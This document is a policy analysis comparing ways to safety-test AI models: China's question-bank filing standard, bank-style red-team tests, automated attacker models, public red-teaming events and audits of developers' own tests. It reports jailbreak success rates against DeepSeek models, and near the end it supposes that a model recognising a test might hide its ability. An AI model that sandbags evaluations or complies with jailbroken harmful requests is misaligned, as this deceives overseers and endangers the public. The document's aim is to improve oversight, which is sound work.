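Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the safety of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to file those services with the authorities before launch. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed this process by the end of 2025. By October 31, 2026, the total was 1,245, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of new filings from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. One test can serve many products under this system. A further 955 applications had only registered with local offices, because they run on a model that somebody had already filed.

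The test follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets it out in full. The standard is a recommended one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but its introduction lists filing as one of its uses. A company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws random samples from them.

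| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 types of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to judge and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

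The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, copyright infringement and answers too unreliable to be useful. The last question bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot can't avoid those subjects entirely.

A full test requires people to judge at least 1,600 answers, which takes 53 hours, or about seven working days, at two minutes an answer. The staff who could test 40 releases in the hypothetical example could give this test to about 720 services, and most of the people judging the answers wouldn't need to be biologists or hackers.

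The test loses depth. Some types of risk, such as disclosing trade secrets, need only 20 of the 2,000 questions, so about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point. The pass mark is a single percentage, so it counts an answer that defames someone the same as one that promotes terrorism. The list of risks has no separate category for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the test sets no pass mark for resisting jailbreaks.

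The standard also sets the size and subjects of the question banks but lets companies write the questions. Two services that each score 92% may have answered quite different questions, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Companies also have an incentive to write easy questions.

Chinese regulators supplement these self-assessments with further testing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reports from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 that companies submitted their test results and question sets, then created accounts through which provincial regulators could test the unreleased model. Some lawyers said the regulator had hired outside agencies to do this, though Bit Wise couldn't identify them. A company whose model fell short adjusted it and tried again, sometimes several times. The government published only the successes, so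 outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

Companies also have to trust the regulator, because it doesn't publish what its tests contain. One company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork, according to Euronews (2024). Specialised agencies now coach companies for the test, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025).

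The regulator may once have required many more test questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000. The current minimum for all three banks together is 3,000. Filing has also become faster in Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that it took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

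### What the Chinese test seems to miss

Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, had a service on the list of completed filings by spring 2025. Later that year, CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model, R1-0528, with a common jailbreak. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, reported that the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models tested.

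TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own computers, so the result excludes any filters on DeepSeek's website. The result therefore doesn't prove that the filed service was unsafe. CAISI also belongs to a government with an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

A private team found a similar pattern through DeepSeek's official API. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, so a test made up only of direct questions would have given it a perfect score. But 98% to 100% of their jailbreak attacks succeeded in every subject, and one jailbreak already public for an earlier model worked unchanged.

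Chinese models did much better on the subjects their government cares about. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with questions based on the Chinese rules. When the researchers added pressure to answer, the Chinese models' compliance fell from 97% to 91%, while other models' fell from 89% to 61%. Developers may be strengthening the behaviour that regulators check and neglecting the rest, but the studies used different models and attacks, so they can't establish whether this is happening.

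Regulators could add attacks while keeping the format. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes a set of 3,100 test cases, based on the current standard's predecessor, and a second version that combines them with typical jailbreaks. A fixed set of jailbreaks would still go out of date. After its experiments on hijacked agents, CAISI concluded that evaluations, in NIST's words, "need to be adaptive".

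### Red-team tests of banks

European financial regulators took the opposite approach and run long tests on few targets. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common procedure for attacking banks and other financial firms with their consent. It drew on CBEST, a British scheme that began in 2014. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 17, 2025, made such tests compulsory for some firms and calls them threat-led penetration tests. Authorities select the firms mainly for their importance to the financial system and their dependence on technology.

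A test goes through these stages:

1. The authority notifies the bank, which forms a small control team. The bank's other staff, including those who defend its network, don't learn about the test.
2. The control team proposes which critical functions to attack, such as payments, and the authority approves the scope.
3. A threat-intelligence firm studies who might really attack this bank and how, and the testers turn its report into scenarios.
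4. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks.
5. The testers and defenders write reports and replay the attacks together, which security specialists call purple teaming.
6. The bank plans its repairs, and the authority issues an attestation that authorities in other EU countries recognise.

Preparation can take six months and the reports several more weeks, so the process can last about a year. A bank normally repeats it at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval.

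The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions but must use external testers for every third test. The detailed rules require an external team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. The testers also need references from earlier jobs and insurance against misconduct and negligence.

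The bank pays for the test, and the rules set no price. Three testers working full time for 12 weeks would put in 180 days. At the invented rate of $2,000 a day used earlier, that is $360,000, not including the threat-intelligence firm's fee or the bank's own staff time. With 4,800 expert-days a year, a regulator could oversee about 27 such tests. That would cover 80 banks on a three-year cycle, but a developer that makes four major releases a year would launch 12 models between tests.

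Several features of security testing at banks would work well for AI. The authority approves the scope before testing starts, so a bank can't steer testers away from its weakest systems. The bank's defenders aren't told about the test, which shows whether they notice an attack. AI testers could similarly use ordinary accounts to see whether the developer's monitoring detects them. A shared attestation might also spare developers repeated tests by different governments.

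Other features of bank testing depend on conditions that AI testing lacks. Europe's banks could hire from an established market of penetration testers. Criminals attack banks constantly, so threat-intelligence firms have real cases to study, whereas there are few known cases of people using chatbots to make biological weapons. A bank tester also has a clear goal, such as gaining control of a payment system. And the bank is already operating when the test begins, so the test doesn't delay a launch.

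The bank and its authority have to trust the testers with live systems and a list of serious weaknesses. Because the results are confidential, the public has to trust all three and can't tell how many break-ins these tests have prevented. The evidence for the design comes mostly from supervisors and participants, who have seen what the tests uncover, and from regulators' decision to make a voluntary procedure compulsory.

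### Models that attack other models

Software can try many attacks on many models. One AI model writes the attacks and another grades the responses. The program uses the grades to improve its next attempt, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier. Experts still have to choose which harms to test for and check the grader, but the same program can then test every new update overnight.

In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) built a program of this kind and tried it on nine recent models, all of which were vulnerable to some degree. They used 25 test cases, picked from 560 in earlier work, because running hundreds of similar attacks on every model isn't always practical. Their grader was right 92% of the time, or about two mistakes in 25 cases. The program can show that a model has this weakness, but a model that fails four cases may be no safer than one that fails six.

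Software can generate more attacks than human testers can, and its attacks sometimes succeed more often. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes JailBench, a Chinese-language test in which software turned 540 harmful prompts into 10,800 attacks. These succeeded significantly more often than attacks written by hand. But the software produced 20 versions of each prompt without adding new subjects, so the attacks would not cover any harm missing from the original 540 prompts.

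*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, covering about 214,000 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security puzzles involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only about 5% of the participants used automation, and they may have been better hackers to begin with. On some puzzles that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

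In a study of adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded in every scenario. Expert time is probably best spent inventing new kinds of attack, which software can then repeat against hundreds of models.

A harder problem is that the attacker, target and grader models may share blind spots. They may have learned from similar data, so if one model would never generate an attack, another may not recognise it. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a harmful answer only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the extra graders catch nothing the first one missed.

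An automated grader can score well overall and still miss many failures. Cui and colleagues compared automated graders with a majority vote of three legal experts on 249 answers, 22 of which broke the rules. A single grader agreed with the experts on 94% of the answers but caught only 13 of the 22 violations. A panel of three models from different companies caught 21 after learning from the experts' corrections. Mixing models and adding human feedback helped, but the experts themselves agreed only moderately well, and if they had all misread a rule, the panel would have been misled too.

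Existing tools have other gaps. Lempinen and colleagues cite reviews finding that some rely on fixed lists of attacks, most treat each run as a separate event even though the answers vary randomly, and few can test audio or video. The regulator also has to trust whoever runs the software. If developers get access to the attacking model, they can train against it until it stops finding anything.

### Opening the test to the public

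In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attacked eight language models at an event supported by the White House. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations on 21 challenges, and judges accepted roughly 15% of the conversations as successful attacks. If each participant had one 50-minute session, they spent about 1,870 hours in total, slightly more than red-teamers spent on the single set of Anthropic safeguards described earlier. Divided evenly, that is 11 hours for each combination of model and challenge, about a third of the time it took to find the serious flaw in those safeguards.

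*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, presented in October 2025, proposes turning such events into a regular public service. It describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024.

The first exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three models in everyday roles, for instance by trying to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food or a film guide to reveal spoilers. For the second, the organisers invited red-teamers from among the 30 highest scorers to a security conference, where two teams attacked office software from four companies. The third, run with a Singaporean government agency, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

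Public exercises are good at finding harms that depend on local knowledge. A Thai speaker may notice an insult that an English-speaking specialist would miss, and a developer can't easily hire people from every community that uses its product. The Singaporean exercise also produced data for new benchmarks, so automated tests can reuse some of what the volunteers found. The American exercises show how organizers can find talent through a public event. A regime short of testers could run an open contest every year and offer the best participants training and paid work.

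The paper argues that most countries could use this approach, but it offers little support because it gives almost no numerical results. Several of its authors also work for the organisations that ran the exercises. Each event covered only a few models. The companies at the conference had applied to take part, which a developer with poor safeguards is less likely to do.

Volunteers can safely test only some risks. No government would want hundreds of strangers collecting instructions for a nerve agent, and a developer won't give them an unreleased model without its safeguards. Organisers have to trust volunteers with whatever the model produces, while volunteers rely on organisers to report findings even when they embarrass a sponsor. Unlike a paid team, volunteers can also skip the dull parts of a model, so a lack of findings in one area may only mean that nobody tested it.

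### Checking the developer's own tests

Developers run many more tests than any outsider does. An auditor can build on that work by examining the methods, watching some of the tests, or repeating a sample to see whether the results match. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR mostly examined evidence that Anthropic had produced.

Auditors can check a developer's tests by repeating a sample of them, which takes much less time than testing the model from scratch. If a review takes 30 expert-days, 4,800 expert-days cover 160 releases, four times as many as full independent tests would. Suppose a developer has run 400 tests and reported 20 of them wrongly. An auditor who repeats 20 tests at random has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. Repeating 60 raises the chance to 96%. The auditor must choose the sample, and the two sides need to agree beforehand how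 large a difference counts as a mismatch.

Repeating a developer's tests can't reveal problems the developer never tested for. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so an auditor could have reproduced every result and still missed the problem. Repeating the tests also wouldn't expose a mistake in their method. If the developer gave the model too little computing power to complete a hacking task, an auditor who copies the procedure will get the same falsely reassuring result.

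An auditor learns more from the complete log of a developer's past test runs than from watching a test. During a visit, the auditor can see whether staff follow the procedure and record inconvenient answers. But the developer can assign its best people to the test that day, and it may already have run the test privately and fixed what went wrong.

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how badly this has gone in other industries. Published reports rarely give the exact test conditions or say whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. The researchers would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

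A full independent test requires less trust in the developer's honesty than a review of the developer's own tests, and an outside team may think of a harm that the developer overlooked. But it repeats a lot of routine work, which outsiders with four weeks may do worse than engineers who know the model. A sensible compromise is to spend perhaps two-thirds of the time checking existing tests and the rest on attacks that the developer didn't try. Evidence is lacking on which split works best, and nobody seems to have given the same model to one team for a review and another for a full test and compared the findings. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and very useful.

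### Sorting models by risk

The table compares the five designs. Its estimates of coverage assume 4,800 expert-days a year and use the invented figures above.

| Design | Models covered | Likely to miss | Who has to trust whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question banks | About 720 | Jailbreaks, rare but severe failures, dangerous abilities | The regulator trusts companies' questions, or tests the model itself | Over 1,200 filings in China, but no published failure rate |
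| Long tests of a few targets | About 27 | Everything in the models that nobody tests | The developer trusts testers with its secrets, and the public trusts both | Years of use in banking, with confidential results |
| Automated attackers | Hundreds or more, if computing is cheap | New kinds of harm, and blind spots that models share | Everyone trusts the grader and whoever maintains it | Good results on known weaknesses, mixed results against people |
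| Public exercises | A few per event | Anything too dangerous or too slow for volunteers | The organisers trust strangers | Many participants, few published findings |
| Review of in-house tests | About 160 | Tests that the developer never ran | The auditor trusts the developer's records | Individual reviews, but no direct comparison with full tests |

Because the designs miss different things, a regime could use several of them and reserve those that take the most expert time for the riskiest models. Suppose it has 4,800 expert-days a year to cover 200 models. It could give every model an automated test and a question bank, using 800 days (four per model) to check the grading. Another 1,200 days would cover 40 reviews of in-house tests, and the remaining 2,800 would allow 20 deep tests of 140 days each. Dividing the time equally would give every model 24 days, which is more than a simple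 chatbot needs and far too little for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

China has partly moved in this direction, since an application that runs on a filed model only has to register. In 2024 a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a thorough process only for high-risk models. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels based on similar reasoning.

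The main objection is that somebody has to sort the models before anyone has tested them properly. If ten of the 200 models are dangerous and the basic test identifies eight, the other two may go on sale after only four days of expert attention. Random checks would probably miss both. Deep-testing five of the 140 models that got only the basic test, chosen at random, would take 700 days and have about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. Using the same 700 days for 23 random reviews would raise that to 30%, although a review might still miss the danger. Improving the basic test seems a better use of the time, with a few surprise checks to discourage companies from training their models to pass it.

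Tiers also give developers a reason to stay just below the line. A company could split its training between two models or describe a powerful agent as a simple assistant. If the line depends on computing power, a developer can calculate exactly where to stop. A rule based on test results is harder to plan around, but a model that recognises the test might hide its ability, and the company would have little reason to check whether it had.

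Sorting by ability alone would also put some models in the wrong tier. A slightly weaker model whose safeguards fail against a public jailbreak can be more dangerous than a stronger model with good safeguards, and if its weights are open, the developer can't repair it later. The criteria should include how easily people can remove the safeguards, how many people will use the model and what tools it will have. Adding these criteria makes the sorting slower and gives companies more to dispute.

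Small developers may object that deep tests cost them too much, while large ones may complain that rivals with similar models escape them. A levy based on revenue would partly address the first complaint. The second is harder to address because any cutoff between tiers will separate some models that are almost the same. Developers should be able to appeal, but the model should stay in the stricter tier until the appeal is decided. Otherwise, companies could avoid the deeper tests by appealing in the weeks before a launch.

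Finally, buyers may read a pass in the lowest tier as proof of safety. A hospital choosing between two assistants might see that both have "passed government testing", although experts spent 140 days on one and four on the other. Regulators can reduce this confusion by requiring companies, wherever they advertise the result, to state the tier, the number of expert-days and the subjects that nobody tested.
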